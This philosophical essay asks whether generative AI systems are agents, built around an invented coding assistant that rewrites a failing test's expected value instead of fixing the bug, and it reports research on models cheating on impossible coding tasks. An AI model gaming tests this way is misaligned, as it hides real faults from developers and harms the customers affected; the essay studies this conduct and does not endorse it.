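# Intentional, Mechanical, Statistical and Dynamical Descriptions of AI Systems, and Whether Generative Models Are Agents

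## What are the four ways of describing an AI system?

A generative model is a computer model trained to produce new text, images or other data resembling its training data. Language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind, and companies now build them into assistants that search the web, write programs and operate other software. People describe such a system in four ways. An intentional description presents it as something that acts for reasons, a mechanical one as a machine whose parts fix its output, a statistical one as a statistical process learned from data, and a dynamical one as a system whose state changes over time by a rule. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of these systems is an agent, meaning a system that acts rather than one to which things merely happen. Much of the disagreement is about whether one of these descriptions rules out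 the others.

In an invented example, an online shop uses a program to calculate delivery charges, and orders of 50 euros or more should ship free. A test (a short piece of code that runs the program and compares the result with an expected value) checks an order of exactly 50 euros. The expected charge is 0, but the program returns 5. The developer tells a coding assistant to make the failing test pass. The assistant edits the program twice, running the test after each edit, and it fails both times. The assistant then opens the test file, changes the expected value from 0 to 5 and runs the test again. The test passes, but the program still charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros, which should ship free.

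| Description | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | For what reason? | The assistant wanted the test to pass and believed that changing the expected value would make it pass. |
| Mechanical | By what workings? | The numbers stored in the model turned the text of the session into a command, and the software around the model ran that command on the test file. |
| Statistical | With what probability, given which data? | For a model with that training data, after that instruction and those two failures, an edit to the test was a likely continuation. |
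| Dynamical | Along what path? | Each failed run added text to the session and moved it towards states from which an edit to the test was the usual next step. |

The case resembles behaviour that researchers have measured. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so models could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of these impossible tasks on one set of large software projects, although the instructions forbade changing the tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on five other benchmark suites generally became more common with successive model releases, until the rate dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

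### What each description claims

The intentional description explains the edit by what the assistant wanted and believed. It also predicts that if the assistant wanted the test to pass, it should look for another route once somebody locks the test file. When Zhong and colleagues let models read the tests but not change them, some cheating continued by other means, such as writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer for that test alone. The restriction worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests. The continued cheating fits the intentional description but doesn't favour it over the others, because a model that gives some probability to each method of cheating would also keep using the methods that remain.

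A mechanical description identifies a system's parts and explains how they are organised and work together to produce its behaviour. The parts may be large (the model, the program that runs its commands, the file system) or small (individual calculations inside the model). The usual test is to change one part and see whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. A mechanical description can include chance, since one of the parts may draw random numbers.

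The difficulty with a statistical description is choosing the conditions, because "How likely was the edit?" has no answer until someone decides which cases count. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of the changes that coding agents submitted to software projects added or modified test files, against 13% of other changes, so it is ordinary for an assistant to change a test. Editing a test to hide a fault is a narrower category, and its frequency depends heavily on how the request is worded. In one of the *ImpossibleBench* comparisons, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks when given a loosely worded instruction, and on 1% when instructed to stop and point out any faulty test. A statistical description can include both figures as probabilities under different conditions.

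The dynamical description is about order and history. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes. In the example, the state includes the text of the session so far and the contents of the files. Two sessions that begin with the same instruction can diverge after one failed run. Zhong and colleagues found a small effect when they let models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. The average cheating rate on the software projects rose from 33% to 38%. Honest performance on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, so feedback does not push every session towards cheating.

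### Why one description does not exclude another

A full account of the calculations inside the model does not by itself contradict the claim that the coding assistant wanted the test to pass. Similarly, "he wanted a haircut" and "he walked over from the station" can both explain why a man is at the barber's, since one gives his reason and the other his route. The two accounts of the assistant conflict only if one adds a premise, such as that nothing acts for reasons if its behaviour follows from calculations. That premise may be right, but it needs its own argument.

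Debates about AI often leave such premises unstated. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and are instead sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. The claim that a system reproduces patterns in data is about where its outputs come from, so it takes a further step to conclude that the system has no beliefs. Hattiangadi supports that step by arguing that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities behind an agent's behaviour.

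Being compatible with the other three descriptions does not make the intentional description true. If someone asks for what reason a storm sank a boat, there is no true answer, because storms have no reasons. Likewise, the mechanical, statistical and dynamical descriptions of the assistant might all be correct while the intentional one is false or, at best, a convenient way of speaking.

### Actions and events

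Everyone agrees that the change to the test file was an event, but they dispute whether it was an action of the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry begins with cases that show different degrees of activity. A fire is active with respect to the log it burns. Ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not, and a long philosophical tradition sets apart a further class of things that people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. My arm can also go up without my raising it, for example if somebody tickles me while I sleep. In the shop example, a freak disk fault could turn the same 0 into a 5 and produce an identical file, but nobody would say that the disk had acted.

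An action may be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. On Davidson's view, this is one event with three descriptions, and the man alerted the burglar unintentionally. Similarly, if the coding assistant acted at all, it may have changed the test intentionally without intentionally overcharging the shop's customers.

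### Three uses of the word "agent"

In a very broad sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains that philosophers usually reserve "agency" for the performance of intentional actions. Intentional agency means acting for reasons, and the usual way to explain such an action is to cite what the agent believes, wants and intends.

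Deliberate agency is more demanding because the agent must weigh reasons before acting. People often act intentionally without doing this. A driver who brakes at a red light, for example, has a reason for braking but does not stop to consider it. Owens argues in *Habitual agency* that much of what people do out of habit is both intentional and free, contrary to the common view of habit as a kind of reflex. So the coding assistant could have had a reason for the edit even if it did not weigh options first. Many assistants write out apparent reasoning before they act, but this is a sign of deliberation only if it helps determine what they do.

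Engineers use the word far more loosely. In the standard textbook sense an agent is anything that takes in observations and produces actions, or in symbols a function

f : O* → A

where O* is the set of all possible sequences of observations and A is the set of available actions. A thermostat is an agent by this definition, and so, trivially, is the coding assistant. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, trace the term from philosophy, where in its narrow sense it means a being with beliefs, desires and intentions, into computer science, where it came to mean a computational entity with properties such as autonomy and responsiveness. They state plainly that the two concepts are not equivalent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, go further and warn in a footnote that they use "pursue" and "choose" only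 as shorthand for computational processes.

A system can fall between a thermostat and a person who acts for reasons. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly modelled agency on human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds.

### How a language model is trained and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its input is a sequence of tokens. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary, of being the next token in the sequence. How the input leads to the output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, stored in the model. With w for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far, the model computes

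P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; w)

for every candidate xₜ₊₁. Given the words "Elephants don't play", in an example from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ChatGPT continues with "chess".

The model only computes probabilities. Separate software generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and feeding the longer sequence back into the model. The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Suppose that after the second failed run the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token that leads to reopening the program and 0.3 to the one that leads to the test file. If the session were continued ten times from that point, the system would turn to the test file in about three of them. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,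 each given the tokens before it.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an optimisation program works through a very large collection of text. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It thereby reduces the average of −log P(actual next token), which is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. After pretraining, the model continues text in ways that resemble its training data.

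Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the optimisation program changes the weights so that attempts with high rewards become more probable. The scores may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. If the only check is whether the tests pass, an attempt that passes by rewriting the tests gets the same reward as one that repairs the program. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a text from the original collection would continue.

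A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Within a session, the accumulated text carries over from one step to the next, along with anything the system has written to files or other storage.

### From a model to an agent system

A language model only produces text, so the coding assistant needs software around the model to open a file. This software runs a loop. It gives the model the developer's instruction and a list of available tools, each with a set format for requesting it. When the model's text contains a request in the right format, such as a request to run the test, the software carries it out and appends the result to the sequence. It then calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit. An agent system is the model together with the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Xi and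 colleagues divide it into a "brain", which is mainly the language model, and modules for perception and action.

When people ask whether "the AI" is an agent, it therefore matters which thing they mean. A file of weights on a disk does nothing. A running model turns text into probabilities, and only the agent system changed the shop's test. Someone could consistently hold that the agent system acts but the model inside it does not, much as one may say that a person acts but their visual cortex does not.

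Staufer and colleagues index only systems that work with limited supervision, pursue a broadly stated objective through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, can change things on a computer, and adapt to new and loosely specified tasks. By the end of 2025 they had documented 30 such products that also met their criteria for impact and availability, and 24 of these had been released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. More than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, though Staufer and colleagues cite this survey with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest.

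The vocabulary is still unsettled. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, notes that no definition of an AI agent is generally accepted and that an OECD report of February 2026 lists around ten. Imprecise terms did limited damage with chatbots, because when a chatbot suggested something, such as changing a test, a person usually had to decide whether to do it. An agent system makes the change itself, perhaps as one of several hundred steps that nobody reads.

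## What makes an action intentional?

Suppose the developer in the shop example reads the session log and asks the coding assistant, "Why did you change the expected value?" The assistant answers, "To make the test pass." Three philosophers who shaped the study of intention would judge the edit by different criteria. Elizabeth Anscombe would count it as intentional if the developer's question has an answer like this one, which gives a reason for acting. Donald Davidson would also require that the reason caused the edit. Michael Bratman would ask whether the assistant had settled on the edit, and what else it did or avoided doing as a result.

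### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. "I was startled" may explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it doesn't give a reason for doing so. Anscombe saw that this definition risked circularity, because anyone who uses reasons for acting to specify the relevant sense of "Why?" must then explain what reasons for acting are.

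She therefore examines how people reject the question. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the question does not apply if the agent is unaware of doing the thing. It also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the spasm that sometimes jerks a person who is falling asleep. In Anscombe's view, "For no particular reason" answers the question rather than rejecting it, much as "None" answers someone who asks how much money you have in your pocket. But she holds that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

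People normally know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If he had butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. It would be absurd for the man to correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, but the coding assistant did much the same to the test.

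The comparison also applies when an assistant says what it is about to do. Suppose it writes "I will now correct the program" but then edits the test instead. The sentence worked like the shopping list if the assistant treats the edit as the mistake and undoes it, and like the detective's record if the assistant only rewords the sentence to match the edit.

On Anscombe's account, the reply "To make the test pass" is weak evidence by itself. She discusses a man who pumps poisoned water into a house and says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She questions whether people can determine their intentions just by stating them. A language model also computes its reply from the text of the session, which already records the edit, so it may be inferring a reason from the log, as a stranger would.

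The developer can learn more by checking whether the assistant's reply fits its behaviour. Anscombe argues that nobody can do something in order to achieve a result while accepting that it won't achieve it. So the developer could point out that the shop will still charge 5 euros for delivery. An assistant that edited the test to get the charges right should dispute this or undo the edit, whereas one that edited it only to get a pass can agree and leave the file as it is. If the assistant's answers and behaviour fit together in this way across many variations of the case, the edit would count as intentional. Nobody would have to find an intention inside the model, because Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature present when it happens.

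In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney use Anscombe's account to conclude firmly that AI systems do not act intentionally. They argue that giving reasons presupposes another conscious being who can understand and challenge them, and that AI systems only simulate this exchange because they lack consciousness. The conclusion depends on the premise about consciousness, which they assert more than they defend. Their requirement is also stricter than Anscombe's, since she allows that animals have intentions, and a cat stalking a bird does not give its reasons to anyone.

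### A reason that causes the action

Anscombe denied that motives are causes. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argues that this leaves out something essential, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. A driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise his arm, which is to signal, but he may raise it only to wave to a friend. Davidson sees no way to explain the "because" in "he raised it because he wanted to signal" except as cause and effect.

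His account can take the form of three conditions. A person does x intentionally, under the description d, if there is some property F such that

1. the person has a favourable attitude towards actions that are F;
2. the person believes that x, described as d, is F;
3. this attitude and this belief cause x in the right way.

In the shop example, x is the edit, d is "changing the expected value to 5" and F is "makes the test pass". For Davidson, the favourable attitude can come from a moral view, a habit of taste, a social convention or a passing urge. It need not be a strong desire or a considered judgement, and he mentions a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. The person need not reason from the attitude and the belief beforehand, as long as someone with time to reflect could have reasoned from them to the action.

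The second condition mentions a description because, as with the man who alerted the burglar, an action may be intentional under only some of its descriptions. An officer who sinks the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz* does not sink the *Bismarck* intentionally, but Davidson still counts the sinking as something the officer did. He holds that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did was intentional under at least one description. Someone who pours away coffee thinking it is tea is the agent of the spill, but someone who spills it because another person jogs their hand is not. By this criterion, the coding assistant was the agent of the overcharging if and only if what it did was intentional under at least one description, even if all it intended was to change a number.

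Davidson also rejects Anscombe's view that people must know what they are doing to do it intentionally. In his example, a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. On this view, an AI assistant that reported its own activity poorly could still act intentionally.

Answering yes on Davidson's account requires evidence about what caused the edit, so the developer would have to vary the supposed belief and the supposed want separately. If the developer tells the assistant that the system restores the original test before every run, the assistant should stop making the edit but keep looking for another way to pass. If the developer instead says that the test no longer matters, the assistant should also stop making the edit, though it should still be able to say that the edit would have worked. If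 the assistant kept making the edit in both cases, the developer would have gained no reason to think that a belief and a want caused it.

### The climber

An action may not be intentional even if a belief and a want cause it. In an example from Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's want and belief made sense of letting go and caused it, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

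Philosophers call such routes from reason to result deviant causal chains. In some, the deviation comes after the agent's bodily movement. A gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning about how to get the result, and the gunman's reasoning did not include the pigs. This doesn't help with the climber, because he loosened his hold and the man fell exactly as his reasoning would have predicted. In his case the deviation comes earlier, between his thought and the movement of his hand. In 1963 Davidson believed that he could say what "in the right way" means without assuming what he was trying to explain, but he later wrote that he despaired of doing so.

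The coding assistant could slip in the same way. Suppose the model has something like a desire for the test to pass and something like a belief that changing the 0 to a 5 would make it pass. Together they give 5 so much weight in the model's calculations that, when the assistant rewrites the test file just to tidy its layout, it writes a 5 by mistake. An observer who found the desire, the belief and their effect on the edit would wrongly conclude that the edit was intentional.

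Christopher Peacocke proposed a remedy in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), arguing that the details of an intentional action depend systematically on the details of the agent's reason. The climber's letting go did not depend on his reason in this way, because his nerves would have opened his hand even if he had wanted to let the rope out slowly. The developer could check for this dependence by telling the assistant that the copy of the test that counts is in another folder. An assistant acting on purpose would go to that folder, while one that had slipped would write 5 in whichever file it was tidying.

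Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) focuses on whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening, rather than on finding the right kind of earlier cause. A driver coasting downhill is guiding the car if he is ready to correct it, even if he never touches the controls. The climber has no such control over his hand. The coding assistant ran the test after each edit and changed its approach when the test failed. This looks like guidance over the session as a whole, but it is little evidence about whether the assistant guided any single token.

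*On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is necessary. This may be right for people, since everyone has long experience of telling a nervous twitch from a decision. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so judgements about them have to rely more on tests like the one with the two folders.

### Intentions as commitments

Davidson later found another gap in his account. A person may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, so there is no action for a belief and a want to cause. He had expected this kind of intending to be simple to explain once he understood intentional action, but he found it the hardest kind to explain and came to regard it as the basic one.

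In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that no combination of beliefs and desires can replace. Suppose a woman can stop at either of two bookshops on her way home and likes them equally. Her desires don't settle which one she will visit, but forming an intention does. She can then work out which road to take. The intention also rules out conflicting plans, such as lending her car to a friend for the afternoon, and she won't reconsider her choice unless something relevant changes. According to Bratman, people need intentions because they lack the time and information to decide everything at the moment of acting, and because they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

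An intention in this sense is different from an expectation. Bratman compares two wartime pilots. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy. The other bombs a munitions factory and knows the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Only the pilot who aims at the children has to work out how to kill them. That pilot would also reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, while the other has no such reason to reject it. This suggests that the assistant in the shop example did not intend to overcharge anybody, even if it foresaw customers would pay too much. It took no steps to make sure they did, and there is no sign that it would have resisted a later repair of the program.

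Bratman also separates doing something intentionally from intending to do it. He imagines a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. If he hits the left target, he does so intentionally, since he was trying to hit it. But he did not strictly intend to hit it. If he had, then by the same reasoning he would also have intended to hit the right one, and it is irrational to intend two things that you believe you can't do together. An agent system that tries several repairs in parallel and expects to keep only one is in a similar position.

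On Bratman's account, the assistant intended to make the edit only if choosing it organised what the assistant did next. If the file was locked, for instance, it should look for a way to unlock it, and it should avoid steps that would undo the edit. An irrelevant message from the developer should not make it reconsider, but an explicit ban on changing tests should.

A language model computes new probabilities at every token from the text so far. It might stay with the edit only because similar text keeps leading to similar probabilities, with no commitment carried from one token to the next. Many assistants write a plan at the start of a session, and this could serve as a commitment, much as a diary does for a forgetful person. An experimenter can test this by deleting the plan from the text halfway through, or replacing it with a different one, and seeing whether the later steps change.

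### Where aboutness comes from

All three accounts rely on the assumption that wants and beliefs are about something. The assistant could have believed that changing the expected value would make the test pass only if one of its states was about the test. Philosophers call this property "intentionality" or, more plainly, "aboutness". The first term is confusing because beliefs, fears and printed sentences have the property but aren't intentions.

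John Searle denies that a computer could have original aboutness merely by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. According to Searle, a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program is not enough for understanding. The computer's symbols have only derived aboutness, like ink on a page, because they are about things only through people's use and interpretation of them. Searle attributes the original aboutness of people's thoughts to the causal powers of the brain.

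Critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Other critics proposed connecting the program to cameras and motors. Searle answered that the man would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. By the same argument, changing real files and receiving real test results would make no difference to whether the coding assistant understands what it is doing.

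Daniel Dennett argues against the idea that people have original aboutness in Searle's sense. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and if a metal slug puts it into the same state, the machine has made an error. The owners move the machine to Panama, where they use it to accept quarter-balboa coins, which trigger the same state. That state now registers quarter-balboas, and an American quarter produces an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

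Most people accept that the machine's aboutness is derived. Dennett then asks the reader to imagine building a robot to protect their frozen body for several centuries. The robot would need to find energy, avoid danger and make plans its builder never foresaw, yet by Searle's standard all its aboutness would come from the builder's purposes. Dennett argues that humans are in the same position, since natural selection built them as machines for preserving genes. He concludes that if derived aboutness is good enough for humans, a machine's aboutness can't be dismissed for being derived.

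The comparison is weakest in treating evolution as a lender of aboutness. The drinks machine's state is about quarters because its owners have thoughts about quarters, but evolution has no thoughts, so Searle can say it has no aboutness to lend. He must then explain how brains came to have aboutness when nothing before them had any. If a history of selection can produce it without a thinker, training might produce it too, since training also keeps what has worked. If selection can't produce it, Searle needs to identify the power of the brain that does, and the phrase "the causal powers of the brain" doesn't identify it. Dennett also claims that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, but his argument about lent aboutness does not depend on this broader claim.

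### Words that refer without a speaker who intends

Ruth Millikan explained how a history of selection could make one thing be about another. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's function as what its ancestors did that explains why things of its kind kept being reproduced. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has this function but fails to perform it, so the theory allows for error. Words have similar histories. Speakers keep using "elephant", and hearers keep responding to it, because in the past it often enough helped them coordinate with each other about elephants.

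Jumbly Grindrod applies this to language models in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024). He argues for testing the models against theories of what gives words their content, because a word can get its content from a language that already exists. Other philosophers had tested them against theories of what gives thoughts their content. Besides Millikan's theory, Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who know the bearer of a name from those who pick the name up from them. Someone who has never met Aristotle can still refer to him by joining the practice of using his name. On such theories, a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model fails every plausible condition for having thoughts.

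When the model repeats "elephant", it is copying the same word that people use, though in an unusual way. One may object that it repeats the word for the wrong reason. Training favoured the word because it made the next token more predictable, not because it helped anyone coordinate over elephants. But the word was predictable in those places because people had been using it to coordinate, and users respond to the model's "elephant" as they would to anyone's.

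If Grindrod is right, the assistant's sentence "I changed the test to make it pass" refers to the test and may well be true, but it doesn't follow that anything intended the change or meant the sentence as an explanation. Meaningful output would then be much weaker evidence of intention in a model than in a human speaker. The argument also undermines the common inference that if a model intends nothing, its words are about nothing.

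### The case that some systems already qualify

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, regardless of what the system is made of. On this view a machine could literally meet Davidson's conditions, and Patrick Butlin argues that some machines come close.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin contrasts supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning compares each output separately with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, an output affects what the system encounters next, and training favours outputs that lead to high reward over a whole episode, so the system comes to exploit the effects of its own outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), he argues that such systems satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency.

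Some of them also contain a model of their environment and use it to search ahead, predicting what would follow from each available action and comparing the results before selecting an action. Butlin thinks this may reasonably be called acting for reasons. It fits Davidson's account fairly closely. The value the system assigns to a result corresponds to the favourable attitude, and the prediction corresponds to the belief. The search connects both to the action in a definite way, which leaves less room for an accident like the climber's.

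It is less clear how far this applies to a coding assistant. Pretraining is much like supervised learning, since it checks each prediction against the token that came next. Reinforcement learning on whole programming sessions brings the assistant closer to Butlin's minimal agency. But the reward changes the weights during training and is usually absent when the assistant is in use. The assistant could then be producing a fixed response, such as editing the test after two failures, that was rewarded in training and now runs without any representation of a goal or a result. No desire would lie behind such a response, whereas a driver who brakes out of habit still wants to avoid a crash. This objection does not apply to systems that search ahead as they run, but it does count against the coding assistant unless experiments on the model's workings show that it compares outcomes in some equivalent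 way.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue on different grounds for the stronger conclusion that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They say their argument is not functionalist, and they leave consciousness out of it. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and defend these as literally true. They then add connections that people accept in other cases, namely that answering a question suggests knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and acting implies an intention. In their view, low-level facts, such as that the system only predicts tokens, do not refute the observations any more than facts about neurons refute observations about people. They reply to examples of mistakes and invented facts that people make mistakes too.

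Some users credited ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned their statements back into questions, with understanding, so the observations need defending. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression of a speaker soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues raise two doubts. The first is that accuracy can decline over long conversations. This is a weak objection, because tired people also lose track of a conversation. The second is that even a system that stayed consistent might only be producing a stronger version of the same illusion. This is more serious, because a better imitation could also make the impression last longer.

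The opening observations can also be read in more than one way. A calculator answers questions and a satnav suggests routes, but hardly anyone infers that these devices know or intend anything. If a model "answers" only in this thin sense, it does not follow that it knows anything. If it answers in the richer sense in which people do, someone who doubts that it has a mind will not accept the observation. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the richer sense suits the model better, because a calculator cannot take up an objection or explain its answer. But the implications they rely on can also be used to argue the opposite. Someone can accept that action implies intention and conclude that the coding assistant did not act, if they are more confident that it has no intentions than that it acted.

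## When is a system better explained by goals than by rules?

People who disagree about whether the coding assistant has intentions can still agree on a good way to predict its behaviour. According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer predicts its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Whether the assistant qualifies then depends on how well its behaviour can be predicted from goals, and whether some simple rule would work just as well.

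### Three stances

Dennett calls a strategy for predicting a system's behavior a stance. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

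The physical stance suits a falling stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg point out in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it travels in a parabola. Newton's laws give the parabola directly.

Someone playing a chess computer can't calculate the currents in its circuits during the game and rarely knows its program well enough to use the design stance. But they can take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and looking for its best move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that this usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, so the player still has to guess among the rest. The physical stance becomes useful again if the computer is damaged, for example by spilled coffee.

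The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies.

### Real patterns

A strategy may predict well without describing anything real. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though there is no such sphere. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity rather than to such a sphere. A centre of gravity is not an extra piece of matter, but it belongs in physics because it describes something about real forces. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

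To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett uses pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, which produces a series of black bars, and a program then adds random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it is much shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until this description saves nothing, and by then the bars are gone. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it. The bars in a noisy picture would still be there if somebody converted it into a string of digits, though hardly anyone would notice them.

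The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on the bars and accepts a high rate of error. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder for each bet. Both do better than chance, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be nothing that makes one right and the other wrong.

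Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could also arrange about ten trillion cells into a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knew this could predict the next move by looking for the best one, which would take far less work than calculating the state of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction might fail, though, because the program could play badly or stray cells could break the machine.

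Nothing in the grid is hidden, so the chess player must be a pattern in the cells. Someone who only applied the rule would predict every cell but miss this pattern, including the fact that many different arrangements of cells amount to the same move.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that behaviour can have a rational order without any such structures, because selection preserves what works. For example, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though those principles are not stated anywhere in the bird. If Dennett is right, a language model's behaviour could be enough to establish that it has beliefs, whereas Fodor's view would also require examining its workings.

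### Beliefs and desires by interpretation

Dennett and Davidson share a view that philosophers call interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show why it matters for language models. They consider the idea that a model, like a photocopier, only transmits what people have written. They argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, much as Grindrod holds. New names are harder to explain this way. Suppose the coding assistant finds two faults in the shop's program and starts calling one of them "the Friday bug". Nobody has used that name for that fault before, so the assistant can't have inherited the name's reference from human text.

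The name could refer to the fault because the assistant intended it to, but only if the assistant has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can easily accept that it does. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On this theory, a system doesn't need consciousness or intelligence to have these states, and very simple creatures can have beliefs.

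*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies interpretationism to a group of simulated characters that Park and colleagues ran with a language model. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character held a long series of conversations during the day, and the party gradually took shape. *AI Wellbeing* argues that, without the goal, little unifies those conversations or explains the party.

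The experimenters wrote the goal into the description, so the day's events can also be explained as the continuation of a text about somebody planning a party. Interpretationists can accept both explanations, because they think the desire consists in the pattern of behaviour, whatever produced it. Someone who shares Fodor's view would ask whether anything inside the system represented the party and steered the conversations towards it.

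In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to ChatGPT. An observer who attributes desires to a system has to decide what counts as the system, and they defend treating each conversation with a model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, a model that argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in another isn't necessarily contradicting itself, because the two conversations are different agents. Similarly, even if the assistant wanted the test to pass in that session, the shop's developer couldn't conclude that the underlying model wants tests to pass in general. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether any such beliefs and desires would belong to a running copy of a model, a single conversation or something similar.

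### Comparing rules with goals by calculation

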